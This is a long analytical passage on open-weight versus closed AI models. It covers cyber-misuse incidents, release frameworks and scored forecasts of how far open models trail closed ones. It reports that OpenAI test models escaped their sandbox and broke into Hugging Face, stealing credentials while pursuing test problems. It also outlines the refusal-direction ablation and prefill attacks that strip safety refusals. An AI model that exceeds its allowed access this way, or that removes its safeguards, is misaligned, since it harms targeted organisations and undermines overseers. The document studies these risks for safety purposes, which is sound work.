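Florian Brand, who works with Lambert on Interconnects, argues that closed models have so far caused more harm than open ones (Lambert, *Lessons from the hacks*, 2026). The public record of cyber incidents fits this. Anthropic reported that China-linked hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in North America, Europe and Asia (OSS Malta, *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*). Google had earlier found government-backed groups using Gemini, and the Addis Ababa hacker used only closed models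 in the attacks that Uren describes.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test problems. This was an accident rather than misuse, but it still counts as harm from closed models.

In October, security teams disclosed an unusual number of serious software flaws, and people began to call the month "Black October". Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that several groups had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. One flaw let an attacker take over the computer running a site. The groups planned to distribute a fix before announcing anything, but word got out more than six hours early. The model helped defenders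 first, but the leak gave attackers a chance to exploit the flaws.

This is reasonable evidence that attackers can do a lot without open weights, but much weaker evidence that open models are less dangerous, because closed developers can see misuse of their models and open developers mostly can't. Google and Anthropic knew about these hackers because they run the services the hackers used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list this loss of visibility as a main risk of publishing weights. They work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, which releases open models.

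If investigators record a share d of all attacks, the true number is the recorded number divided by d. Suppose they have recorded 20 attacks with closed models and two with open ones. If they record 40% of attacks with closed models and 4% of those with open ones, attackers have used each kind 50 times. Nobody knows the real shares, so a count of known incidents can't show which kind of model causes more harm.

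The Hugging Face case shows how hard it can be to trace the model behind an attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not say whether the attacker had used a closed or an open model. The public found out five days later when OpenAI came forward, as Sherman recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). If a criminal had run an open model on a private server, no developer would have had records to check.

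Past harm is also weak evidence of the harm stronger models could cause. *Beyond the Binary* warned in July 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse was not evidence of safety. Most of the record comes from a time when open models were clearly worse at hacking. K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only about a month by early December 2026, and an attack can take longer than that to prepare, discover and trace.

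A first month with no known attacks would be unsurprising even for a dangerous model. Suppose a model leads to an average of one serious attack a month, and the attacks happen independently. The chance of a month without any is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If investigators can link only one attack in ten to the model, the chance that they link none in a month is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%.

Lambert's view shifted during the autumn. Early in October he wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month or more since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. By the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by this but was nervous about it and wasn't sure "fine" was the right word. He now expects a costly, turbulent period of repair.

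He also gives a good reason why harm might lag behind capability. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 could steal files from a user's computer, but only if the user visited a web page prepared by the attacker. Finding the flaw was one of several steps, and some of the other steps still need people, money and time.

### An open model on the defending side

Hugging Face hosts open models, so it had unusual expertise when OpenAI's models attacked it. They got in through a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers run their code. Over a weekend, they stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face found that they had reached some internal datasets but saw no sign that they had altered the public models on its site.

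An AI system that sorts security alerts detected the intrusion. Hugging Face staff then tried to use leading closed models to analyse the log and find out what the attacker had done. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. It took hours, and the company says such work usually takes days.

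The six steps for marginal risk can also help judge a benefit like this. The fair comparison is with what Hugging Face would have done without a strong open model. It might have used a weaker one, worked by hand, or persuaded a closed provider to lift the filters. Hugging Face saved days by using AI at all, so only part of the saving is due to open weights. A closed developer could also approve trusted defenders in advance, which would prevent the refusals.

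Approval would not have solved the other problem, that the log contained live credentials. Because the model ran locally, none of them left Hugging Face's systems. The company advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

ekr (2026), a working paper on AI security policy, notes that a model trained by an untrusted developer may behave maliciously even when it runs on the user's own hardware. It concludes that people need both hosted and open-weight models from developers they trust. Tse and colleagues add that products built on the same open model share its flaws. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model depends on users to install the new version.

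Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that they sometimes do, but it concerns one technically strong company with plenty of hardware. A small firm or a local hospital would find it much harder to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 during an emergency.

### Safety research that needs the weights

Outside researchers can usually see only a closed model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read and change its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They can retrain the model and test the result, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, so some published work can't be repeated.

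Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits open weights with much of what researchers know about how shallow refusals are. It cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who gave chat models harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activations. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction r, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from each activation x as the model ran:

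x′ = x − (x · r) r.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, largely stopped refusing harmful requests when one direction was removed from their internal activations. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Safety training had apparently made refusal depend mostly on this direction, which anyone with the weights could remove without retraining.

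In another 2024 study that Thinking Machines cites, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training, one token at a time. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens of an answer. A safety-trained model would begin with a refusal and stay consistent with it, but if someone forced it to begin with a few words of agreement, it often went on to give the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues then trained a model on answers that started harmfully and turned into refusals, which made it harder to attack in several ways.

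Both studies help attackers as well as developers. The method for removing the refusal direction is public and takes few resources, so it makes the safeguards of every later open release less reliable. But developers are better off knowing this than relying on refusals that don't last. Tse and colleagues cite equally discouraging research on making models "unlearn" dangerous facts, in which as few as ten unrelated training examples broke leading methods. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between the same model with and without safeguards grows with the model's size.

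Arditi's and Qi's teams worked with ordinary chat models. With open reasoning models, researchers can also study the chain of thought. An important question is whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. Someone with the weights can stop a model halfway, change a number or delete a step, and let it continue. If deleting a step that the answer supposedly depended on doesn't change the answer, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it. The s1 team made a simple change of this kind when it added "Wait" to keep a model thinking.

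This matters because developers increasingly rely on chains of thought to catch bad behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was extending its monitoring of them. Outsiders saw only a few lines of what the internal model had written, such as "However task impossible, peers doing it." Lambert argues that the public needs the exact prompts and details of the model's training, because without them outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had told the model not to hack.

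He considers open models the best way available to study such risks in public, and thinks it lucky that they trail by only three to nine months. But they are an imperfect substitute, because a model stronger than any open one carried out most of the break-in, and that model's persistence may have come from training that open developers haven't copied. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that researchers can't tell from the weights alone where a model's biases came from or whether it had already seen the questions in a test. They need the training data for that, and most developers of open-weight models keep it private.

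### Proposed rules for releasing weights

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves what is safe to publish. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before releasing the model, but that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Several groups have proposed more systematic approaches.

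In July 2026, Thinking Machines suggested widening access in stages. A developer would first offer a model to a limited group through a monitored service, so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses. Approved users could then fine-tune it while the developer still held the weights, and approved safety researchers could study its internals. General access through a monitored service would follow. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supported going further, and might never do so.

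Thinking Machines had used part of this approach on its own Inkling models. It ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. None of these versions gave much more help than existing open models, so the company released the weights. It sells fine-tuning through a hosted service, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends. It hasn't said what evidence should allow a model to move up a stage, and the length and value of any delay depend on that.

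Some developers already have a short first stage, though they don't call it one. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12 days. That is long enough for evaluators to run some tests, but far too short for most organisations to fix the problems they find.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. To choose the zone, the developer considers what the model could do after a well-resourced attacker had retrained it, who might use it, and where. The developer then compares the resulting danger with society's ability to withstand it. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable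 next year if defences improve.

The framework proposes lower limits for open models than for closed ones because nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights. Its example of good practice is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, which approved security partners tested before the company offered it more widely and eventually published the weights. The framework has no numerical limits for combining these judgements, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

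The framework also calls for the most testing of models that exceed the closed frontier and the least of those well below it. This saves effort on harmless releases, but if closed developers jump ahead, an open model drops into a category with less testing without becoming any safer. Periodic reviews of the total risk, which Tse and colleagues also recommend, would partly correct for this.

In the United States, the argument is about what the law should require. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited, but wants compulsory safety testing for sufficiently powerful ones, tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale copying of models. The law firm finds Anthropic's worries about cyber attacks credible, but objects that restrictions may favour large AI companies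 and won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

The July letter defending open weights eventually had 235 signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) interprets it as an attempt to prevent government limits. The letter argues that closed models are not automatically safe, since attackers can breach or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The Hugging Face break-in, shortly before the letter, was an example.

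Lambert opposes a ban on Chinese open models because he expects someone to publish equally capable weights anyway. A ban would then only delay the harm, and it might make defenders feel less urgency. The strength of his case depends partly on how long a ban would hold and what defenders would do with the extra time.

### Why release decisions change the forecast

The lag measured so far combines the time open developers take to build a model with the time they wait before publishing it. Until now most have waited only days or weeks, so the lag has mainly reflected building time. Under the proposed rules, waiting could become a large part of the total.

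Let t_i be the time developer i needs to match a closed model, and w_i the time it then waits. The capability becomes public at

T = the smallest value of t_i + w_i among all developers.

Suppose three developers can match a new closed model after five, six and nine months. The table shows when each would publish its weights if some of them added a four-month staged release.

| Who adds four months | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | First weights public |
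|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 6 | 9 | Month 5 |
| Only A | 9 | 6 | 9 | Month 6 |
| A and B | 9 | 10 | 9 | Month 9 |
| All three | 9 | 10 | 13 | Month 9 |

A careful developer acting alone gains defenders only one month, but they gain four if its closest rival does the same. A law that applied to A but not B would also gain only one month, which is why so much of the American debate is about what Chinese companies will do. Those companies have shown some concern about the risks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro. Lambert expects the Chinese government to stop encouraging open releases if they spread serious dangers. In October, Interconnects reported new regulatory controls in the United States and China.

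The developers' decisions also affect one another. Once one developer publishes a model, equally capable models from others add little further risk. Those developers then have less reason to wait, so one early release can lead several others. Thinking Machines used this reasoning for Inkling, pointing out that equally capable models were already available to download.

A forecaster who extrapolates from past lags assumes that these decisions won't change. If A and B have an even chance of agreeing to wait, the first weights are equally likely to appear in month five or month nine, so the average forecast is month seven, even though nobody in the example would publish then.

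## Forecasts on record and how they fared

Few forecasts about open models give a date, a probability and a test that could prove them wrong. In 2024 forecasters often assumed that open models would trail closed ones by one to two years, which soon proved too long. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking skills, experts' estimates of how long open models would take to match it ranged from six months to a year and a half. Open models matched it on the British government's test after about seven months, though other tests produce very different figures.

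### What people expected in 2024

In 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked, in a list of questions about the future of AI, how long open models would take to reproduce the best closed one. He wrote that this delay had stayed at about 24 months since GPT-2, and his latest example was the time from GPT-4 to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A market on the play-money betting site Manifold, *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, copies his wording. It measures the delay as the time between the release of the best open-weight model and the earlier date when a closed model with at least the same average score first became available to a broad audience.

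By release dates, the lag in that example is only 16 months, from March 2023 to July 2024. It is close to 24 months if counted from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, 218 days before the launch. Under the 24-month rule, an open model would have matched o1-preview in September 2026. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on many tests 20 months earlier. Even by Cloutier and colleagues' stricter count, in which open models took 8.5 months, the rule was wrong by more than 15 months.

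Manifold's version of the question is about 2027. In May 2026 the expected delay was 9.3 months, but very few people had traded. Those traders gave a 50% chance to a delay of more than six months and 6% to more than 24. The small chance of a very long delay raises the average, so the median of six months describes their view better.

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. It suggested that the gap might shrink if Meta opened Llama 4, which the company planned to train with far more compute. The gap did shrink, to about three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, although a change of method may explain part of the difference. But DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, rather than Meta, did most of the catching up, and developers on OpenRouter almost entirely stopped using Meta's models.

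### Questions about the frontier and about test scores

Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model* is a set of questions about 1 January of different years. In December 2024, forecasters on the site put the chance at 15% for 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. If "frontier" means at least level with the best public closed model, the answer was no for both 2025 and 2026. One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score,

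(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The two forecasts score 0.02 and 0.06, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Two results are too few to show forecasting skill. The questions also asked only about 1 January, so a forecaster could be right every year and still miss months in which an open model was at or near the top. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models in July 2024 and fell behind that September. R1, which prompted the loudest claims that open models had caught up, came out 19 days after the date in the 2025 question.

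Forecasters on the same site also estimated the chance that OpenAI would release an open model that reached the top 35 of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before October 2025. In September 2025, 21 of them put it at 16% in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025). OpenAI had already released gpt-oss in August, so the 16% reflected doubt about the model's rank, not about whether OpenAI would publish weights.

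The Manifold market *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* concerns a benchmark of science questions. It resolves yes if the best open-weight model is at most seven percentage points behind the best model at the end of 2026. When the market opened in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3.1 405B by 59.4% to 51.1%, a gap of 8.3 points. Traders later recorded gaps of 4.2 and 11.1 points, and in October 2025 they put the chance of a yes at 49%.

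The market will now probably resolve yes. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. With an open model at 90%, a closed one would need more than 97% to change the result. The gap in points shrank because both scores were approaching 100%, so it doesn't show that open models have become relatively better at science. In 2024 the open model gave 1.2 times as many wrong answers as the closed one, and in 2026 it gave 2.5 times as many. One trader had warned that the market would almost always resolve yes if the test became too easy.

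A forecast's probability can depend heavily on the exact criteria. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model*, an automated forecast from mid-2026, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will lead a major general ranking on at least 91 days of 2027, a quarter of the year. It gives a 35–45% chance that one will reach first place at all. Together these imply that a model that got there would have only about a one-in-three chance of leading for the required 91 days. That seems reasonable, since the median leader has lasted only about seven weeks. Reporting the 13% as the chance of open models "catching up" would leave out most of what the forecast predicts.

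### Lambert's forecast of a widening gap

Early in 2026, Lambert argued that the best open models would soon fall further behind the best closed ones in overall ability. He repeated this in April in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He thought open models kept up well on popular benchmarks but couldn't yet match closed models as agents that work reliably in many situations. He expected them to stay fairly close in narrower areas such as writing and running code, because developers can learn a lot from public code.

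By December 2026, most measurements showed no such widening. Epoch AI's average gap had barely changed, AISI's cyber estimate had shortened, and when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the model was only 64 days behind on the general index that Raschka used. Lambert's own figures also fell. In April he wrote of a delay of 6 to 18 months, and later in the year he wrote of 3 to 9 months.

His argument isn't refuted, though. "Near future" has no end date, and in May the lag was already eight to ten months on private tests of unfamiliar work, which are closer to what he had in mind than the public tests. His narrower forecast about code has done well.

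He also guessed that a model like Mythos would have about 8 trillion parameters and need on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at some $10,000 a day. He expected this cost to keep many attackers out, but stressed that the figures were only meant to show his thinking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a third of his guess, and AISI paid about $42 for each of its successful attacks. Attackers can rent a share of a server and pay by the token, so the daily cost of the whole machine would never have kept many of them out.

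### How long open models would need to match Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, giving defenders a head start whose value depended on how soon an open model would catch up. Within days, several well-informed people estimated when that would happen.

Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, expected it to take "something like six months", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Dario Amodei suspected that open-source and Chinese developers would need six to twelve months, according to Oninvest's account of an April interview. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected other companies to have similar systems in a few months and comparable Chinese open-weight models to follow "a year to a year and a half later" (Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful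 AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026)). In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months.

The closest thing to an official answer is a test published on 8 December, in which AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, the June version. Mythos 5 should be at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so the date to compare with these forecasts is 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, 211 days (6.9 months) after Anthropic's announcement.

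| Forecaster | Estimate | Implied date | Compared with 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos, April | About 6 months | Early October 2026 | About a month too early |
| Amodei, April | 6–12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 | Within the range, near its start |
| Lambert, April | 6–18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | Within the range, near its start |
| Clark, April | 12–18 months | April to October 2027 | At least five months too late |
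| Anthropic, June | 6–12 months, many companies | December 2026 to June 2027 | One open model about a month early |

Stamos did best, and he took the most risk by naming a single figure. Lambert's range was twice as wide as Amodei's, which made it easier to hit. Lambert was describing the usual delay rather than predicting a date for Mythos, and he said he was unsure whether open models were keeping up in cyber security.

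The accuracy of Clark's forecast depends on how one reads it. His "year to a year and a half" could start in April or a few months later, once rival companies had caught up, and the later start would make the error larger. But Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported the same remark as a forecast that open models would get there within a year and a half, and under that wording November 2026 counts as a success.

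Amodei overestimated how far behind his closed rivals were. In May he guessed that other laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12" months behind. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then performed almost as well as Mythos in British tests, within weeks of Mythos's announcement.

Others expected open models to catch up much faster than they did. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, said in July that what is frontier this month "is open-weight in a few weeks" (quoted in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*). On AISI's networks, the shortest lag so far between frontier and open models is about four and a half months.

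### What counts as matching Mythos

The November date comes from one kind of test. On others, open models caught up with Mythos much earlier or still haven't.

Some sceptics thought Mythos's lead was small. The security company AISLE said in the spring that cheaper models could find the same bugs. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* agrees that Mythos wasn't dramatically ahead of GPT-5.5 at most cyber tasks, but it disputes AISLE's result and argues that Mythos was better at finding and exploiting flaws.

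In June the security company Semgrep tested how well models find one common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to open a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Opus 4.6, the best Claude model tested, scored 37%, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Semgrep titled its post "We have Mythos at home", but Drew Dennison, its technology chief, told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning flaws into working attacks and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". Semgrep also warned that its results came from only one run on one dataset. GPT-5.5 scored 61% when given Semgrep's own software for locating the parts of a program worth checking, so the tools made a much larger difference than the choice between GLM and Claude.

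| Test of an open model | Result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep's test of finding one kind of flaw | GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (Mythos not compared) | June 2026 |
| AISI's network The Last Ones | Kimi K3 completed it once in ten runs, Mythos Preview three times | July 2026 |
| Running code through 41 browser flaws | Kimi K3 succeeded on none, top American models on 20 on average | July 2026 |
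| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 scored 160, Mythos Preview 165 | October 2026 |
| AISI's newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 | November 2026 weights |

Open models needed less than four months to become "comparable" if that means being able to complete a long attack at least once, and nearly everyone's estimate was too long. If it means reliably turning browser flaws into attacks, open models were far from comparable in July, and AISI's December test didn't measure that skill. Amodei's and Clark's ranges could still prove right under this second definition.

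K3 looked closer to the frontier on another test, CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular uses to test models on long cyber tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Closed models first succeeded early in 2026, and K3 followed in July, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But Irregular found the best closed models clearly more reliable over a long operation. A forecasting question about K3's lag behind closed models would therefore have resolved at a few months if it measured time to first success, but would not yet have resolved if it required equal success rates.

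Anyone writing such a question in April would have had to choose among these meanings before knowing how the models would differ. None of the forecasters in the table named a test. This is understandable, because they were speaking to journalists or writing essays, but it means a determined supporter could defend almost any of their estimates.

### A baseline that needs no expertise

A useful check on any expert is whether a very simple rule would have done as well. For open models, the obvious rule is that the next lag will be about the same as past ones:

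forecast date = closed model's announcement + average earlier lag.

In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. In April 2026, a reader could have added that gap to 7 April and forecast that an open model would match Mythos between early August and early December, with a midpoint of 7 October. The matching model's weights came out four weeks after that midpoint. This method was about as accurate as Stamos's forecast. The midpoint of Amodei's range was about two months too late, Lambert's five months and Clark's eight.

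The result depends partly on a lucky choice of numbers. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of about three months was just as easy to find and would have given a date in early July, four months too early. With the rule, a forecaster doesn't need to judge Mythos but still has to decide which earlier lags are relevant.

A fairer trial uses the same kind of test throughout and predicts each new lag only from those before it. If L₁ to Lₙ₋₁ are the earlier lags, the forecast for the next one is

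(L₁ + … + Lₙ₋₁) / (n − 1).

The next table applies this to open models on AISI's simulated networks, measuring each model's lag up to its launch. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, so its lag is at least seven months.

| Open model | Lag in months | Forecast from the average | Forecast from the last lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 or more | None | None |
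| GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.3 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 6.4 | 5.3 |

Forecasts based on the average lag were off by almost nothing for GLM-5.2, 1.7 months for K3 and 1.9 months for K3.1 Pro, a mean error of 1.2 months. Repeating the last lag did slightly better, with a mean error of 0.8 months, because the lags became shorter each time. Three forecasts are too few to show that this will continue. Moonshot may be better at this kind of task than DeepSeek or Z.ai, and AISI used harder networks for the last model.

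The same approach works less well for general ability. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64, so repeating the last lag would have given a forecast that was off by 31 days, about half the actual lag. An error of a few weeks is small compared with the disagreement among experts about Mythos, but large for a defender who has only two months.

### Why the jump misled forecasters

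Clark and Lambert had good reason to expect a longer wait than the baseline implied, because Mythos Preview looked like a sudden jump. Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's account of failing to predict the jump, describes a similar one in general ability. Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had been rising by about 15.7 points a year, but it rose by roughly eight points, about six months' progress at the earlier rate, in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

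There are two ways to forecast what followers do after such a jump. One assumes that they keep improving at their old pace. They then need the usual lag L plus the extra progress J that the leader has just made:

steady pace: L + J = 6 + 7 = 13 months.

The other assumes that they learn how to make the same jump and repeat it after the usual delay:

fixed lag: L = 6 months.

The first method gives May 2027, which is inside Clark's range, and the second gives October 2026. The result on AISI's networks was much closer to the second. This fits the cycle of jumps and catching up that Cloutier and colleagues described, and is a reason to doubt forecasts that extend the followers' old trend line.

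But this is only one case, and the jump is disputed. *How good is Mythos?* looks at CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software flaws, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Mythos's score was almost exactly what the existing trend predicted. If J was in fact close to zero, the two methods give the same date, so the outcome can't show which is more accurate. The steady-pace method could still prove right about turning browser flaws into attacks, where the top American models were far ahead of K3 in July.

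The baseline would also have correctly predicted what AISI declined to guess in July. But one success isn't enough to assume that every jump will be copied on schedule, especially if the next jump depends on a method its developer keeps secret.

### Forecasts of AI progress in general

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (expert forecasters with strong records on other subjects) and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year,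 and they reached 94% by September.

The Mythos forecasts fit this pattern only partly. Todd found people at leading companies slightly too optimistic about AI. Clark works for one of these companies, yet he expected open models to advance more slowly than they did. He may have underestimated his competitors rather than the technology.

Forecasts of the lag are also less affected by the error that Todd found. Someone who expects both the closed and the open model a year later than they arrive will still get the lag between them right. This helps explain how a crude baseline could do well in a period when most forecasters were surprised. A forecast of the lag alone won't help a government that needs to know when the open model will arrive, because that also depends on when the closed model appears.

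### Models that companies hold back

Carlini's question measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to a broad audience. That was sensible in 2024, but Mythos Preview never became broadly available. Under Carlini's wording, the lag would be measured from the public release of Fable 5, which puts K3.1 Pro 148 days behind in general ability rather than 211. Fable 5 also came with strict limits on hacking, so K3.1 Pro may be the first model at its level of hacking skill that anyone could use freely, which would make the lag in that skill zero or less.

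Governments can also affect when a closed model counts as available. An American order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos, so the model's availability differed by country until the order was lifted, as SC Media notes. According to Martin, Anthropic announced on 8 December that no customer would be allowed to use Claude to research ways of breaking encryption. If other companies do the same, there will soon be no public closed model to compare open ones with on that skill.

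In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal-only model that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). It was a noticeable improvement, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro therefore matched a model that Anthropic had already surpassed internally. Outside forecasters can't say how long open models will take to match the internal one, because nobody outside the company can test it.

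Open models are hard to forecast because companies can change their plans after a forecast is made. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI expected Meta to matter most, but Meta later kept its best models closed. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing it. If the filtering had worked better, every forecast about Mythos would have been scored against a later model, even though Moonshot would still have had the capability at the same time.

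### Forecasts about harm

People have made far fewer scorable forecasts about safety effects. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published one of the most careful official attempts in 2025. It said the spread of AI hacking tools was "highly likely" to give more governments and other groups the ability to break into computers by 2027 (NCSC). It also said the growing use of AI in British infrastructure "almost certainly" gave attackers more targets.

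British officials use these phrases for fixed ranges of probability. "Highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The events being forecast are not clearly defined, however. The first statement would be true whether one more criminal group had an AI tool or a thousand more did. Neither statement separates open models from closed ones, so even a perfect record of attacks couldn't show whether open weights had made the difference.

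The centre's newer forecast, which Martin reports, is easier to check. The centre predicts that open-weight models will match the closed models of late 2026 at some point in 2027. AISI could test this by running the next strong open models on Zero Energy, its hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra has broken into. The baseline lag of four to seven months, counted from early December, gives a date between April and July 2027. The forecast would be correct even with a lag of a year, so a success would be little evidence of the centre's skill, while a failure would mean that open models had fallen unusually far behind.

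But this forecast, like nearly all of those about Mythos, is about what models can do. Lambert came closer to forecasting harm in April, when he wrote that Mythos-like tools would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". Nobody could settle a bet on that claim, but a forecaster could instead give the probability that, by the end of 2027, investigators will publicly trace an attack costing more than $100 million to an open-weight model. If they traced one, the answer would be clear, but if they didn't, it could mean either that no such attack had happened or that nobody had been able to trace the model.
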